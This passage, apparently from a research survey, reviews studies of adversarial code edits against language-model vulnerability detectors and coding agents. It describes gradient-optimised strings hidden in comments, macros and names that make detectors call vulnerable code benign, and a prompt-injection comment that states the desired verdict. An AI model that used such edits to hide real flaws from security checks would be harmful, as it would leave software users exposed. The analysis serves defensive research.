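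The 94.38% may overstate the problem. The two datasets contain the same vulnerable functions, yet recall rises from 84.97% to 96.98% when the safe code in the test changes. The two test sets must therefore contain different vulnerable functions, and some of those in the patched test may have been in the training data for the unrelated one. If so, the model had already been trained on near-copies of the patched functions labeled "vulnerable". The model trained and tested on patched pairs avoids this overlap, and its difference of 10.0 points is still very small.

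Huang and colleagues found that explanations reduced false alarms on patched code, but recall fell almost as much, so the model mostly flagged less code overall. Explanations raised the difference between recall and the false-alarm rate from 2.6 to 4.8 points after training on unrelated code, but lowered it from 10.0 to 5.9 after training on pairs.

The researchers also applied seven semantics-preserving edits, including renaming and adding dead code, comments and white space. F1 fell by 3.86 to 7.21 percentage points for models trained only on labels, and mostly by no more than 1.12 points for models trained with explanations. This is better evidence that explanations help, but the edits were fixed, and the researchers did not search for the most damaging version. The models trained with explanations also did poorly on pairs of vulnerable and patched code even without the edits, so their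 performance there had little room to fall.

Finally, Huang and colleagues tested whether detection depends on how much a patch changes. They retrained the models on complete pairs and grouped the test pairs by CodeBLEU, a score that compares the text, syntax and data flow of two pieces of code. With labels only, Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose from 53.79% on the most similar pairs to 64.11% on the least similar. The correlation between similarity and accuracy was statistically significant for all five models but weak, between −0.03 and −0.07. As the researchers point out, larger patches also give a careful human more evidence, so this result adds little support for shortcut learning. It does show that the models can distinguish some patched code from the vulnerable original.

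An evaluator model then classified the errors in the explanations that accompanied wrong verdicts. False alarms more often involved misread control flow or errors about library functions, while missed vulnerabilities more often involved confusion about the type of flaw or about concurrent code. These categories describe the models' written explanations, which may not reflect how they reached their verdicts. These results do not show how models that are much larger behave when prompted without such training.

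### Clone detectors and compiled code

Shortcut learning isn't specific to vulnerability detection, but its effects depend on the task. Yang, Shi and colleagues used the renaming attack ALERT against clone detectors, which judge whether two pieces of code do the same thing. It changed 27.79% of CodeBERT's correct predictions and 7.96% of GraphCodeBERT's. On vulnerability detection, however, GraphCodeBERT was easier to fool than CodeBERT. A model that withstands renaming on one task may therefore fail on another.

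Clone detection may be easier to make robust because its training data includes pairs of code fragments that look different but do the same thing. A model has to ignore at least some differences in form to classify those pairs correctly. Datasets of single vulnerable functions contain no such pairs.

Binary-code similarity models compare compiled functions, for instance to find a library with a known flaw inside a product whose source code isn't available. Renaming a local variable usually has no effect on them because the compiler discards the name, so an attacker has to change the machine instructions instead. For example, an instruction that sets a register to zero by loading the number zero can be replaced with one that combines the register with itself using "exclusive or". On common processors, the replacement also changes status flags, so this rewrite too preserves behavior only if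 no later instruction depends on the old flag values.

*Fool Me If You Can* (2026) tested six such models with eight semantics-preserving transformations. Robustness depended heavily on how each model's software prepared the code, on the model's architecture and on the features it used. If the software replaces every memory address with the same placeholder, for example, an edit that changes only addresses can't affect the model's output. The study also found that the range of equivalent instructions available in a binary limits what an attacker can do.

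## Measured robustness of large language models used as vulnerability detectors

A general language model can look for flaws without training on labelled vulnerable functions, so it may avoid some of the shortcuts that fine-tuned detectors learn from a single dataset. It could still rely on names and comments, which usually match what ordinary code does. Results so far vary widely. Sun and colleagues made GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, lose 87% of its detections, but in tests by Wu and colleagues its accuracy changed by only about 4%.

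### Five edits with one string each

Sun and colleagues tested six models on 5,000 C and C++ functions, all labelled vulnerable. Four have open weights: Llama-3.1-8B, StarCoder2-15B, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and CodeAstra, a 7-billion-parameter model specialised for vulnerability detection. The other two, GPT-4o and GPT-5-mini, are available only through OpenAI's service.

The attack has five variants: renaming a variable, adding a comment, adding an unused macro (a named abbreviation for a piece of code), adding a block that the compiler's preprocessor skips, and adding a branch that never runs. Each edit includes a short string chosen to make the model more likely to answer "benign".

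The researchers found these strings with greedy coordinate gradient, a search that uses gradients to propose token replacements, tries some of them on the model and keeps the best. If edit *t* puts string *σ* into function *c*, the search maximises

log *p*(benign | *t*(*c*, *σ*)) − log *p*(vulnerable | *t*(*c*, *σ*)),

averaged over ten vulnerable functions. Averaging favours strings that work on many functions. The researchers then used each string unchanged on every function that the model had detected. ALERT and most of the other attacks described earlier start a new search for each program, but here the attacker pays for one search and afterwards needs only one query per function and edit.

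For the transfer attacks, the researchers tuned the strings on Qwen2.5-Coder-14B and applied them to all six models. They also tuned strings directly on Llama, CodeAstra and StarCoder2 in what they call on-target attacks.

### Complete resistance

Union attack success is the share of initially detected vulnerabilities that at least one of the five edits hides. Complete resistance is the share that stay detected under all five, so

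complete resistance = 1 − union attack success.

CodeAstra detected 3,454 of the 5,000 functions before any edit, a recall of 69.08%. Under the on-target attacks, it still detected only 4 of these no matter which edit the researchers used, so its complete resistance was 0.12% (4/3,454). If the attacker picks a working edit for each function that has one, recall falls to 0.08%.

The false-positive rates in the table come from a separate set of 500 safe functions. The last column gives recall after the transfer attacks.

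| Model | Clean recall | False-positive rate | Complete resistance, transfer | Complete resistance, on-target | Recall left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 31.04% | 16.8% | 0.32% | 0.13% | 0.10% |
| CodeAstra | 69.08% | 70.0% | 5.00% | 0.12% | 3.45% |
| StarCoder2-15B | 99.04% | – | 12.28% | 9.61% | 12.16% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 22.42% | 11.0% | 0.62% | – | 0.14% |
| GPT-4o | 46.00% | 36.2% | 13.00% | – | 5.98% |
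| GPT-5-mini | 73.62% | 54.4% | 55.96% | – | 41.20% |

GPT-5-mini was much more robust than the other models. No single edit made it miss more than 28.14% of the vulnerabilities it had detected before the edit, while the skipped block alone made GPT-4o miss 71.61% of those it had detected.

The edits tend to succeed on the same functions. If they worked independently, the share of GPT-5-mini's detections that survived all five would be

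0.894 × 0.817 × 0.719 × 0.784 × 0.824 = 0.34,

but the measured share is 0.56. For GPT-4o, the same calculation gives 3%, against a measured 13%. Some detections therefore seem to be fragile in several ways at once, while others withstand everything in the test.

Complete resistance can only fall as researchers add more edits, so these figures are upper limits. A single edit can be enough to lower them. Under transfer, the macro hid 86.83% of StarCoder2's detections, and none of the other edits hid more than 4%. Moving the on-target comment from before the function to after it raised the success rate on Llama from 42.01% to 74.94%, but the figures for complete resistance include only comments placed before the function.

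Random variation could make GPT-5-mini look less robust than it is. Its service doesn't let users turn off random sampling, and testing five edits per function gives the model five chances to answer "benign" by accident. If a model gave that answer 5% of the time regardless of the edits, it would lose about 23% of its detections over five tries (1 − 0.95⁵). The researchers report checking the effect of sampling only for GPT-4o, whose union attack success was 87.00% without random sampling and 85.19% with it.

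### Optimised and random strings

Optimising the text of a comment accounts for most of its effect on detection. Sun and colleagues found that a comment filled with random tokens hid 13.2% of detections, while an optimised string of the same length hid 91.5%.

Renaming identifiers at random made the models miss between 7% and 30% of the vulnerabilities they had previously detected, depending on the model. Names tuned on another model made them miss between 1.31% and 34.66%. Since these ranges overlap, tuning names on another model may bring little or no benefit over random choice. Tuning them on the target model can be much more effective, as on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, where it raised the share of missed detections from 26.94% with transferred names to 92.60%.

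That gap is also a reason for caution about GPT-5-mini, which the researchers could test only with strings tuned on other models. Names tuned on the larger Qwen model raised the success rate of renaming on GPT-5-mini only from 10.62% to 13.4%. This makes it less likely that GPT-5-mini resisted because the substitute model was weak, but it doesn't show how well GPT-5-mini would withstand an attack tuned on its own weights.

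Tuning on the target model doesn't always find the worst case either. On CodeAstra, it raised the success rate of renaming from 4.72% to 85.41% but lowered the success rate of the skipped block from 42.59% to 16.62%. The search on CodeAstra could have used the borrowed string for the skipped block but evidently failed to find it. An attacker who tried both strings would leave the model with fewer detections than either column of the table implies.

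All these figures have wide margins of error. When the researchers repeated the on-target renaming attack with three different sets of tuning functions, its success rate averaged 80.7% on CodeAstra (standard deviation 9.1 points) and 31.1% on Llama (standard deviation 11.3 points). Most of the other results come from a single run.

The researchers also tried a much cruder attack, a comment containing the answer they wanted the detector to give. Without any optimisation, it succeeded between 55% and 99% of the time, depending on the model. They excluded it from their main results because it exploits the answer format. The attack is a form of prompt injection, in which a model treats text in the data as part of its instructions. The optimised comments may work partly in the same way, in which case a model could fail this test even if it understood the code well.

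### What a clean detection is worth

CodeAstra flagged 69.08% of the vulnerable functions and 70.0% of the safe ones. On these figures, it can't distinguish the two at all, so most of its 3,454 "detections" are little evidence that it recognised a flaw. Its complete resistance of 0.12% is a sound measure of how easily someone can change its answers, but the model had hardly any ability to detect vulnerabilities before the attack.

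The other models are better, though not by much. Recall exceeds the false-positive rate by 9.8 percentage points for GPT-4o, 11.4 for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, 14.2 for Llama and 19.2 for GPT-5-mini. StarCoder2 flagged nearly every vulnerable function, but without a false-positive rate it is unclear whether it would have flagged nearly every safe one too. Sun and colleagues question whether CodeAstra and GPT-5-mini are fit to decide which code gets accepted, even when there is no attacker.

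A further test applied the edits to safe functions that the models had correctly labelled "benign". All of them kept that label, which the researchers take as evidence that the attack is targeted and doesn't just disrupt the model. But the strings push answers towards "benign", so a string that made a model answer "benign" to everything would produce the same result. Applying the edits to safe functions that a model had wrongly flagged would be more informative. If those labels also changed to "benign", the string would probably be acting on the answer directly, regardless of what the code contains.

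These results are limited because the study uses single functions without their callers, many of the optimised names look unnatural, and the researchers couldn't run the edited code.

### Obfuscation can hide flaws or expose them

Attackers can change a model's answers without optimising anything. Li, Li and colleagues applied their 19 obfuscation techniques, in 12 groups, to 565 vulnerable files in C, C++, Python and Solidity, a language for blockchain programs. They then tested 15 language models from the OpenAI, DeepSeek, Qwen and Llama families.

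Each model listed the vulnerabilities it found in a file, and another language model compared the list with the known flaw. A detection counted only if the list included the right type of flaw. A result is "lost" if the model listed the right type before obfuscation but not afterwards, and "gained" if the reverse was true.

The table shows averages across the 15 models. The researchers report losses and gains as shares of all tests. The last column shows the losses divided by the share of files on which the models succeeded before obfuscation.

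| Language | Files | Right type before | Lost | Gained | Lost, as a share of earlier successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solidity | 128 | 58% | 10.7% | 8.1% | 18% |
| C++ | 84 | 19% | 9.2% | 6.4% | 48% |
| Python | 210 | 17% | 7.5% | 6.7% | 44% |
| C | 143 | 15% | 8.4% | 7.1% | 58% |

Li, Li and colleagues conclude that Solidity is the most sensitive language and that C and C++ are comparatively stable, but the last column suggests the opposite. A model can lose only the detections it had, and the models started with many more in Solidity. In C, they lost more than half of their initial detections.

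The gains are the more surprising result. DeepSeek-V3, for instance, named the right flaw in 24% of the original Python files, 28% after renaming, 29% after comment removal and 31% after reformatting. The rise after reformatting is a net gain of about 15 files.

Li, Li and colleagues suggest that obfuscation sometimes removes misleading cues, so that the model concentrates on what the code does. This may be true, but there are at least two simpler explanations. The scoring accepts a list of any length, so a model that lists more flaws when code looks strange will name the right one more often. Random variation between runs would also produce gains that nearly balance the losses. The researchers set the sampling randomness close to zero, which reduces this variation but may not remove it, because a model's service can still give different answers to the same input. Repeated runs on the original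 files would show how much of the change random variation could explain.

Results under a looser scoring rule support the explanation about suspicion. When the researchers accepted any reported vulnerability, right or wrong, Qwen2.5-14B's success rate on C rose from 39% to 80% after renaming, which didn't change the flaws. Under the same rule, GPT-4o succeeded on 98% of the original C++ files, although it named the right type of vulnerability in only 26%. All the files were vulnerable, so the experiment doesn't show how often the models would have reported vulnerabilities in safe code.

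Some techniques reduced detection far more than others. Virtualisation, which adds an interpreter for an invented language, made models miss about 80% of the flaws they had previously detected in C and C++. Mixing in a second programming language made them miss about 75%. On C, virtualisation reduced DeepSeek-R1's success rate from 29% to 5%.

These rates depend on whether the flaws survived GPT-4o's rewriting. The researchers say they checked every rewritten file by hand and corrected the mistakes. Checking all 6,780 files would take about 3,400 hours at the half-hour per program that experts needed in the study by Li, Tang and colleagues, so the check was probably quicker and less thorough. Errors seem most likely under virtualisation, which requires a complete rewrite, so some of its 80% may come from files that no longer contain the flaw.

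### Model size and reasoning

Li, Li and colleagues also report that models below 8 billion parameters are less stable under obfuscation, and that increasing size beyond that helps little. Only two of their models are smaller than 8 billion parameters, and both are 7-billion-parameter Qwen models, so the boundary could reflect something about those two models. They also contradict this finding in a summary of the same results, where they write that models with 8 billion parameters or more are often less stable.

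The success rates don't show an obvious boundary. On C, Qwen2.5-7B fell from 8% to an average of 6% over the 12 groups of techniques, and Llama-3.3-70B from 16% to 11%. Both lost between a quarter and a third of their success, although one model is ten times the size of the other. (These are net changes, in which gains can cancel losses.)

The researchers also claim that reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering, do better on ordinary code but are more sensitive to obfuscation in the Qwen and Llama families. Their results for the original files only partly support the first half of this claim. They compared six reasoning models with similar non-reasoning models in each of the four languages. The reasoning model scored higher in 8 of the 24 comparisons, lower in 13 and the same in 3.

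The reasoning models' greater sensitivity to obfuscation may partly reflect their starting scores. On C, a reasoning version of Qwen2.5-32B fell from 18% to an average of about 10%, while the ordinary version rose from 8% to 13%. A model that starts with more correct answers can lose more of them, and an unusually high first score will tend to fall on any second test. Reasoning models may still be more sensitive, but a fair test would compare the models on files that both had solved before obfuscation.

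### Two coding agents

In the same study, Li, Li and colleagues also tested two agents, GitHub Copilot running GPT-5 and Codex running GPT-5-Codex, on only 40 files. For each of the four languages, they chose the five files where obfuscation had caused the most losses for the language models and the five where it had caused the most gains.

On the 20 files chosen for losses, Copilot found the right flaw in 18 before obfuscation and in 16 after renaming. Codex found it in 15 both times, while GPT-4o's count fell from 15 to 5.

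The comparison favours the agents because the researchers chose the files on which GPT-4o and the other language models had done worst, and didn't use the agents' results in choosing. Files that are hard for one group of models may not be hard for another, so the agents would probably have looked more stable even if they were no more robust in general. The agents also use newer models than GPT-4o, and the study has no results for GPT-5 outside an agent, so it can't show whether any improvement came from the agents' tools or only from the newer model.

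The researchers ran DeepSeek-V3 inside Copilot to try to separate the model's effect from Copilot's. In Python, DeepSeek-V3 did about as well inside Copilot as on its own, so they attribute Copilot's weaker Python results to GPT-5. The experiment used five Python files, and every case in which DeepSeek-V3 did worse inside Copilot involved the same file.

Both agents still missed flaws in C and C++ code obfuscated by virtualisation. According to the paper's summary, obfuscation affects agents and ordinary language models almost identically. That is hard to reconcile with the counts above or with the paper's description of the agents as substantially more robust. Neither statement has much support, because so few files were tested.

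### Language models against a fine-tuned transformer

Wu and colleagues compared six language models with UniXcoder, the older transformer described earlier, which they fine-tuned on BigVul. They applied six kinds of edit from earlier research to 100 vulnerable and 100 safe C and C++ functions from BigVul.

Before the edits, UniXcoder had an F1 score of about 0.85, and the large language models scored between 0.61 and 0.66. UniXcoder led partly because it was the only model trained on BigVul's labels. Zhang and Chen's audit showed that many of those labels are wrong, and a model trained on the dataset can learn its labelling patterns as well as the real vulnerabilities in it.

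The researchers measured robustness by the average relative change in accuracy, so a fall from 60% to 54% counts as 10%. Across all edits, GPT-4o's accuracy changed least, by about 4.4%, followed by UniXcoder's at 6.1%. Llama 4 Scout's changed by 18.7% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 19.1%. The next table gives the results by language for the four kinds of edit that work in both C and C++.

| Model | C | C++ |
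|---|---|---|
| UniXcoder | −2.5% | −6.9% |
| GPT-4o | −6.3% | +6.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | −17.3% | −10.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −17.4% | −19.3% |
| Llama 4 Scout | −21.7% | −20.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −29.1% | −31.5% |

Renaming and fake sanitisation (code that appears to make untrusted input safe but doesn't) misled every model. Macros with reassuring names mostly failed to. One kind of edit made Qwen3, Claude and Gemini more likely to answer "vulnerable" and the other models less likely to, so an attacker who used it without testing first might draw attention to the flaw.

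Wu and colleagues conclude that clean performance and robustness are nearly unrelated. Their results show that a model with a good clean score isn't necessarily robust, but they are weak evidence about the general relationship because six of the seven models have almost the same clean score. UniXcoder, the only model with a clearly better clean score, was also the second most robust.

GPT-4o's positive figure for C++ shows a problem with the measure. The figure is positive because the model's accuracy rose after the edits, and Wu and colleagues attribute this rise largely to its low starting accuracy on the functions used for one of the edits.

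### Why the results for GPT-4o differ so much

All three studies tested GPT-4o, which makes it easier to see how much their methods matter.

| Study | Edits | What it measures | Result for GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | Five, with optimised strings | Detections lost to at least one edit | 87% |
| Li, Li and colleagues | 12 groups of obfuscation techniques, not optimised | Files for which the model names the right type of flaw | On C, from 16% to 9% on average |
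| Wu and colleagues | Six kinds, not optimised for the model | Average relative change in accuracy | About 4.4% |

The strength of the edits probably explains much of the difference. Sun and colleagues let the attacker use optimised strings and keep the best of five attempts, and their random edits did far less damage. The amount of code an edit covers also matters. Their renaming attack changed one variable and hid 31.09% of GPT-4o's detections. Li, Li and colleagues replaced every name in a file, which reduced GPT-4o's success from 16% to 7% on C, but only from 68% to 66% on Solidity.

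The scoring widens the gap because gains elsewhere can offset lost detections in the other two studies, but not in the results of Sun and colleagues.

The studies also used different prompts. Sun and colleagues asked for a short labelled answer with no explanation, which gives a model without built-in reasoning no room to examine the code before answering. Li, Li and colleagues asked for a list of flaws. But the strings still worked with a plainer question that the search had never used, succeeding 97.23% of the time in comments and 99.73% in skipped blocks. None of the studies tests whether asking for a careful analysis first would have protected GPT-4o.

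Newer models aren't consistently more robust. GPT-5-mini kept 56% of its detections, compared with 13% for GPT-4o, but Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both from 2025, were less stable than GPT-4o under the edits that Wu and colleagues used.

None of the three studies tested a model released in 2026. Their newest models are GPT-5-mini and the versions of GPT-5 inside the two coding agents, so this section has no figure for the complete resistance of a current frontier model. Zhu and colleagues tested a 2026 model, GPT-5.6 Sol, but gave it a whole codebase and tools for searching the code.

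## Measured robustness of agents that search whole repositories

The evidence is mixed on how well agents withstand semantics-preserving edits. Renaming lowered agents' success by less than one percentage point in one study and by 40 points in another. Agents could be much harder to mislead than models that only read code, because an agent that suspects a vulnerability can write an input that should trigger it, run the program and look for a crash. A semantics-preserving edit doesn't change the outcome of that test.

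### What running the program can restore

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) is the benchmark that Zhu and colleagues later used. It contains 1,507 known vulnerabilities from 188 C and C++ projects. The agent gets the source code and a script that runs the vulnerable program with memory checks on. It can submit an input, read the result and try again. In the benchmark's main setting, the agent also gets a description of the flaw, but Zhu and colleagues used the hardest level, which omits it.

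If a rewrite preserves a program's behaviour, including its memory errors, any input that crashes the original also crashes the rewritten version. For example, a 16-character text overflows the buffer in the renamed, reordered and refactored versions of `save_tag`. A tool that tried inputs in a fixed order, without reading the code, would find the crash after the same number of attempts in every version.

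Automated tools that search for flaws without reading the code are slow. Wang and colleagues cite a median of 324 days for such tools to reveal flaws in continuously tested projects. Agents are faster because they read the code to decide which inputs to try. A semantics-preserving edit doesn't change which inputs trigger a flaw, but it can keep the agent from trying those inputs.

In *Capture the Flags*, Honarvar, Coppock and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 16 small Python security exercises in which the agent must recover a hidden text called a flag. They ran 13 configurations of nine models five times on each version of each exercise, so every rate below comes from 1,040 attempts.

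| Edit | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 98.0% |
| Renaming | 97.3% |
| Added comments | 97.0% |
| Redundant conditionals | 95.1% |
| Unused functions | 94.3% |
| Dead loops | 88.5% |
| All four insertions | 64.0% |
| Renaming and all four insertions | 55.7% |
| Obfuscation tool | 28.4% |

If the four insertions acted independently, combining them would leave a success rate of about 82%, but the measured rate was 64.0%. The combined version contains about as much added code as a version with one kind of insertion, so length alone doesn't explain the difference. Agents made nearly twice as many tool calls on the combined version as on the original, mostly to run Python code, search for keywords and print short passages. Across the whole experiment, 97.9% of failures occurred because the agent reached the limit of 200,000 tokens per run, so a higher limit might have prevented some of them.

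The obfuscation tool encrypts text strings and compresses the code, so an agent usually has to unpack the program before reading it. But three of the 16 exercises only require the agent to run a supplied script, and the agents solved these under every edit. Without those three, success under the obfuscation tool would drop from 28.4% to about 12% ((0.284 × 16 − 3)/13 = 0.12). Running the program therefore fully protected agents against the edits only where they didn't need to understand the code.

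Agents can also withstand renaming without running any code. *AgentXploit* tested an agent that had to search repositories for a path from an attacker's input to a dangerous operation without executing the code. The researchers renamed functions, classes and variables, removed comments and moved the relevant file. The agent found the path in 43 of 60 runs before these changes and 41 afterwards, a difference that could easily be chance. It may have helped that many of the dangerous operations, such as running a system command, use standard functions whose names a project can't change. The researchers did not test larger refactorings.

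### Refactorings that lower agents' success

Zhu and colleagues tested the 21 refactorings they had mined from commits. They normally made three attempts on each version of a program, with a limit of $2 or 100 steps per attempt. Across six combinations of model and agent software, the mean success rate fell from 32.8% to 20.4%. The best combination, GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex, fell from 63.3% to 36.8%. The weakest, GLM-5.3 with Anthropic's Claude Code, fell from 10.0% to about 6%.

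They also tested GPT-5.6 Sol on six synthetic edits from earlier research, and its success rate across them averaged 49.7%. The table lists every rate, rounded down to a whole number.

| Edit | GPT-5.6 Sol | Mean of six combinations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | 32% |
| Synthetic: renaming | 23% | – |
| Raw pointers to objects that free their own memory | 25% | 11% |
| Global variables to object state | 29% | 24% |
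| Functions to templates | 30% | 18% |
| Checks before memory operations | 30% | 20% |
| Locks on shared data | 30% | 26% |
| Blocking calls to asynchronous ones | 30% | 20% |
| Synthetic: loops to recursion | 31% | – |
| Shared logic to helpers | 33% | 18% |
| Constant calculations moved out of loops | 33% | 20% |
| Imperative to functional style | 36% | 20% |
| Renaming with aliases | 36% | 17% |
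| Branches for platforms or versions | 36% | 21% |
| Checks on return values | 36% | 16% |
| Branches to lookup tables | 40% | 23% |
| Nested branches to early exits | 40% | 22% |
| Defaults for missing input | 40% | 22% |
| Loops to parallel loops | 40% | 21% |
| New data layout | 40% | 23% |
| Shared code to an abstract base class | 41% | 15% |
| Dead code removal | 43% | 18% |
| Fixed buffers to containers | 44% | 16% |
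| Synthetic: dead-code insertion | 53% | – |
| Classes to plain structures | 55% | 25% |
| Synthetic: comment removal | 58% | – |
| Synthetic: `if`-`else` to `switch` | 65% | – |
| Synthetic: reformatting | 66% | – |

Renaming, one of the six synthetic edits, lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's success more than any refactoring did. Average success was still higher under the synthetic edits than under the refactorings, because four of the synthetic edits had little effect. The refactorings were more consistent, with 20 of the 21 bringing success below 45%.

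In the earlier example from Mongoose, a networking library, GPT-5.6 Sol connected the two calls involved in the flaw before a refactoring put them in separate files. After the refactoring, it failed to connect them and used up its budget on a false lead.

In most failed runs, the agent stopped before using up the budget. Zhu and colleagues examined 109 failed runs on six tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol had solved in their original form. In about 80% of these runs, the agent produced an input that triggered no vulnerability and then stopped, although the benchmark's script shows whether an input causes a crash. The failed runs generated an average of 7,091 output tokens, compared with 8,685 for the successful ones.

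Agents also stop early on unmodified code. In *AgentXploit*'s main experiment, Codex declared itself finished without a working attack in 92 of 216 runs, and it had budget left in 88 of those 92. Refactoring may therefore lower success partly by giving agents more plausible places to stop.

### Larger budgets, combined edits and attempts to undo them

Zhu and colleagues ran most of their further tests on the two most damaging refactorings from each of their three families. Under these six refactorings, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded about 30% of the time with the usual $2 budget. Its success rate rose to about 42% with $4 and no further with $8, while its rate on the original code stayed at 63.3%. The larger budgets therefore recovered roughly a third of the loss.

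The failure analysis suggests why the gain stopped there. If 70% of runs fail and a fifth of those run out of money, a larger budget can make at most another 14% of all runs succeed, which is close to the observed gain of 12 points. A larger budget can't help an agent that stops on its own. Telling the agent to continue until it has a working input might help more, and *AgentXploit* provides some support for this. It gave Codex such an instruction and four times the token limit, and success on unmodified code rose from 38.4% to 45.8%.

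More reasoning did not close the gap between original and refactored code. With the budget fixed at $2, GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate on the original code rose from 20.0% without reasoning to 63.3% at high effort, then fell to 58.3% at maximum effort. Under the six refactorings, its success rate never exceeded 33.2%.

Combining refactorings lowered success further. Applying only one of three refactorings (extracting shared logic, checking return values or moving calculations out of loops) gave an average success rate of 34.4%. Applying two gave 26.7%, and applying all three gave 20.0%.

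The researchers also let the agent rewrite the transformed code before analysing it, with a separate budget that the paper gives as both $6 and $8, three or four times the usual amount. When they told the agent which edit it was facing, rewriting recovered 25.9 percentage points on synthetic edits but only 3.5 on refactorings. The 25.9-point figure presumably covers only the strongest synthetic edits, because adding it to the average for all six would give a rate well above the original 63.3%.

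This fits the earlier point that misleading names are easier to neutralise than ordinary refactorings, but the rewriting itself may also do harm. On four tasks with an original success rate of 50.0%, extracting shared logic lowered success to 41.7%, and the opposite edit, moving helpers back into their callers, lowered it to 8.3%. The other three refactorings tested in both directions also lowered success each way. So by trying to undo a refactoring, the agent could have removed one obstacle and added another. Having the agent rewrite the original code before it attempts the tasks would show how much harm the rewriting causes.

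### How far these results reach

Zhu and colleagues describe selecting 186 tasks, each from a different project, but their success rates suggest that the main experiment used far fewer. Most of the rates are multiples of one thirtieth, as 10 tasks with three runs each would produce. Most of the others fit 27, 24 or 18 runs, possibly because some refactorings didn't suit every task. The paper is inconsistent about this, since two of the synthetic rates would need 60 runs and a table of edit sizes lists 17 or 18 samples for each refactoring.

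If there were only 10 tasks, the difference between 30.0% and 33.3% is a single run, so the order of the refactorings in the table means little. The overall drop is more reliable, since the gap between the original code and the six strongest refactorings stayed between 32.8 and 34.8 points with nine runs per task. Repeated runs reduce the effect of chance on those tasks, but they can't show that other software would give similar results.

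The choice of tasks may also exaggerate the drop. The researchers used only tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex had solved within 20 minutes at extra-high reasoning effort. A program can take many equivalent forms, some easier for an agent than others. Programs that the agent solved as written are more likely to be in an easy form, so almost any rewrite will make them harder on average. This could help explain why a refactoring and its opposite both lower success. It can't explain the whole effect, because an agent that didn't depend on the form of the code would do equally well on every version. Including tasks that the agent at first failed would show how often a rewrite makes a flaw easier to find.

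The models' training data may also have included the original code or reports of its flaws, which would give the models an advantage on the original version. Wang and colleagues found no strong sign of this on the benchmark, but they tested models from 2025 and earlier.

Some refactorings also add checks or replace buffers, which could make the task harder even for an agent that understood the code perfectly. The researchers confirmed that one known input still triggered each flaw, but an edit could have blocked other inputs that were easier to find. This probably isn't the main reason success fell, because refactorings that changed only structure lowered it about as much as those meant to make the code more robust.

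### Agents that repair known problems

Mahmud and colleagues measured much smaller effects when agents fixed reported problems in Python repositories. They tested four models, each with two scaffolds (the software that gives a model its tools and manages its work), on 28 tasks from one benchmark and 26 from another, for a total of 16 configurations.

The success rate fell in 13 of the 16 configurations, and the drop was statistically significant in six. Chance alone would produce about 0.4 significant drops among 16 configurations, so the effect is almost certainly real. The largest drop was 6.7 percentage points, for Claude Opus 4.5 with mini-SWE agent, a simple scaffold. Three tasks accounted for about two thirds of that drop.

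No model was consistently the most robust. On one benchmark, Qwen 3.6-27B lost 0.2 points with the mini-SWE agent scaffold and 5.5 with OpenCode, a more elaborate scaffold. Because the scaffold can affect the loss this much, it is hard to compare the models in Zhu and colleagues' study, where each ran in only one.

Among successful repairs, the edits raised costs by 4.0% to 22.9% on the first benchmark. On the second, costs rose by 8.8% to 12.6% with OpenCode and hardly changed with mini-SWE agent. Agents can therefore often still repair the edited code by doing more work, which the success rate doesn't show.

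Some failures were clearly linked to the edits. In one run, planted strings like those described earlier misled Claude Opus 4.5's search. In another, Kimi K2.5 attributed a failing test to a string that the researchers had split in two, and submitted its incorrect repair.

### Why the effects differ so much

Part of the difference comes from what the agent knows at the start. A repair agent gets a problem report that describes the failure and often contains words to search for. The agents in Zhu and colleagues' study got no description and had to find the flaw and construct an input that triggered it. In C and C++, doing so can require relating sizes and lengths set in different files, and misleading names or a new helper function can keep the agent from connecting them. The Python exercises in *Capture the Flags* are small enough for an agent to read in full.

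The edits also differed, with Mahmud and colleagues making small local ones while many of the refactorings moved code between functions. Size alone probably doesn't explain the difference in results, since it was a poor predictor of how much damage a refactoring did. For renaming, Honarvar and colleagues used random names, while Zhu and colleagues suggest that confusing names caused much of the damage in their test.

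All three studies chose tasks that strong models could already solve, but the agents had different margins for error. Their success rates before the transformations were 98.0% in *Capture the Flags* and about 76% to 89% in the repair study, depending on the scaffold and benchmark. An agent slowed by a transformation can still complete a task it solves easily, but may fail one it barely solves.

No study has tested the same agents and edits on both repair and vulnerability discovery, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from the task and how much from the edits. Li, Li and colleagues tested two coding agents on 40 obfuscated files, but their results don't answer this question either.

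### Transformation as protection

Zhu and colleagues propose refactoring as a defence for the many organisations that can't afford to search their own software with the best agents. Confusing an attacker's agent could give these organisations time to repair flaws. If every run had the same independent chance of success, GPT-5.6 Sol would need an average of 1.6 runs to find a flaw in the original code, 2.7 after one refactoring and 5 after the strongest combination of refactorings. Refactoring would therefore slow an attacker who can afford five runs, but not stop them.

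The edits hinder an auditor's agent as well as an attacker's. The owner can avoid this problem by auditing the original code and releasing only the transformed version. Outside researchers and companies that rely on the software see only the released code, so they are less likely to find a flaw, and it may go unreported for longer.

An open-source project cannot easily keep its original code private, because its public history contains earlier versions, which some agents restored in Mahmud and colleagues' study. This kind of protection suits JavaScript better, since a website can send transformed code to visitors' browsers while the original stays private.

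*Hardening JavaScript Programs against LLM-Based Vulnerability Detection* (2026) proposes a tool that generates semantics-preserving transformations. In one example, the added code cleans an unused copy of the input, then strips characters from the real input and later puts them back. Codex reported no flaw because it concluded that the program had made the input safe. It had run a small test, but the test addressed the wrong question and reinforced its mistaken view.

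*Acoda* (2026) uses a genetic search over eight obfuscation methods to make code harder for language models to analyse. *Cheap to Hypothesize, Costly to Verify* (2026) points out that such defences still face the problem of influencing which suspicions an agent spends effort testing when the defender doesn't know where the real flaws are. A defender can refactor a whole repository without knowing this, but can't predict the effect on any particular flaw. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, adding locks to shared data lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate from 63.3% to 30.0% but raised Claude Sonnet 5's from 16.7% to 26.7%.

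## Defences: normalising code, training on variants and checking consistency

A defender can convert code to a standard form before passing it to the detector, train the detector on rewritten code, or run the detector on several versions of the code and compare the results. A fair test of any of these defences uses an attacker who knows about the defence and adapts to it. For example, retraining a detector may make an old set of adversarial names ineffective only because the weights have changed, and a new search against the retrained detector may find others that work.

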